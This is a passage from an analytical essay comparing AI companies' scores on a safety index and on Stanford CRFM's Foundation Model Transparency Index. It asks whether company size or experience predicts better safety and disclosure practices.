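The five AI companies average 1.32, and the four labs in larger businesses average 1.21. Without xAI, which has little of the long experience the argument relies on, the labs' average rises to 1.40. With so few companies, these differences mean little. Google and Meta scored higher than Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, so money and staff may help. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which are no longer small, scored higher than Google and Meta without running a search engine or a social network.

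Google and Meta also did no better on current harms than they did overall, even though experienced privacy and incident teams should help most in that area. This may be partly because they have more users, including more children, and so more opportunities to cause harm. The reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

The grades have weaknesses as a test of this argument. User privacy is only one of 37 indicators, so PrivacyLib would barely raise Meta's grade even if it worked perfectly. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute also did not grade Microsoft or Amazon, so the company with the best-documented system of delegated review is missing. The institute's previous edition had similar results at the top, and Cumming (2025) announced it in *AI company safety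 practices fall short of public commitments* with a warning that applied to both large and small companies.

Transparency scores don't follow company size either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and practices. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the small image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 41, down 17 points from the year before, and Meta's score fell by 29. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those with consumer products, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before they buy.

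In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which covers Gemini 2.5, Google earned a point on only five of the first 20 questions, which are about training data. For several of the others, Google said that detailed answers could help attackers plant false data or reconstruct the data it had used. This is a reasonable concern about datasets, but it doesn't justify withholding the name of the person who can stop a launch.
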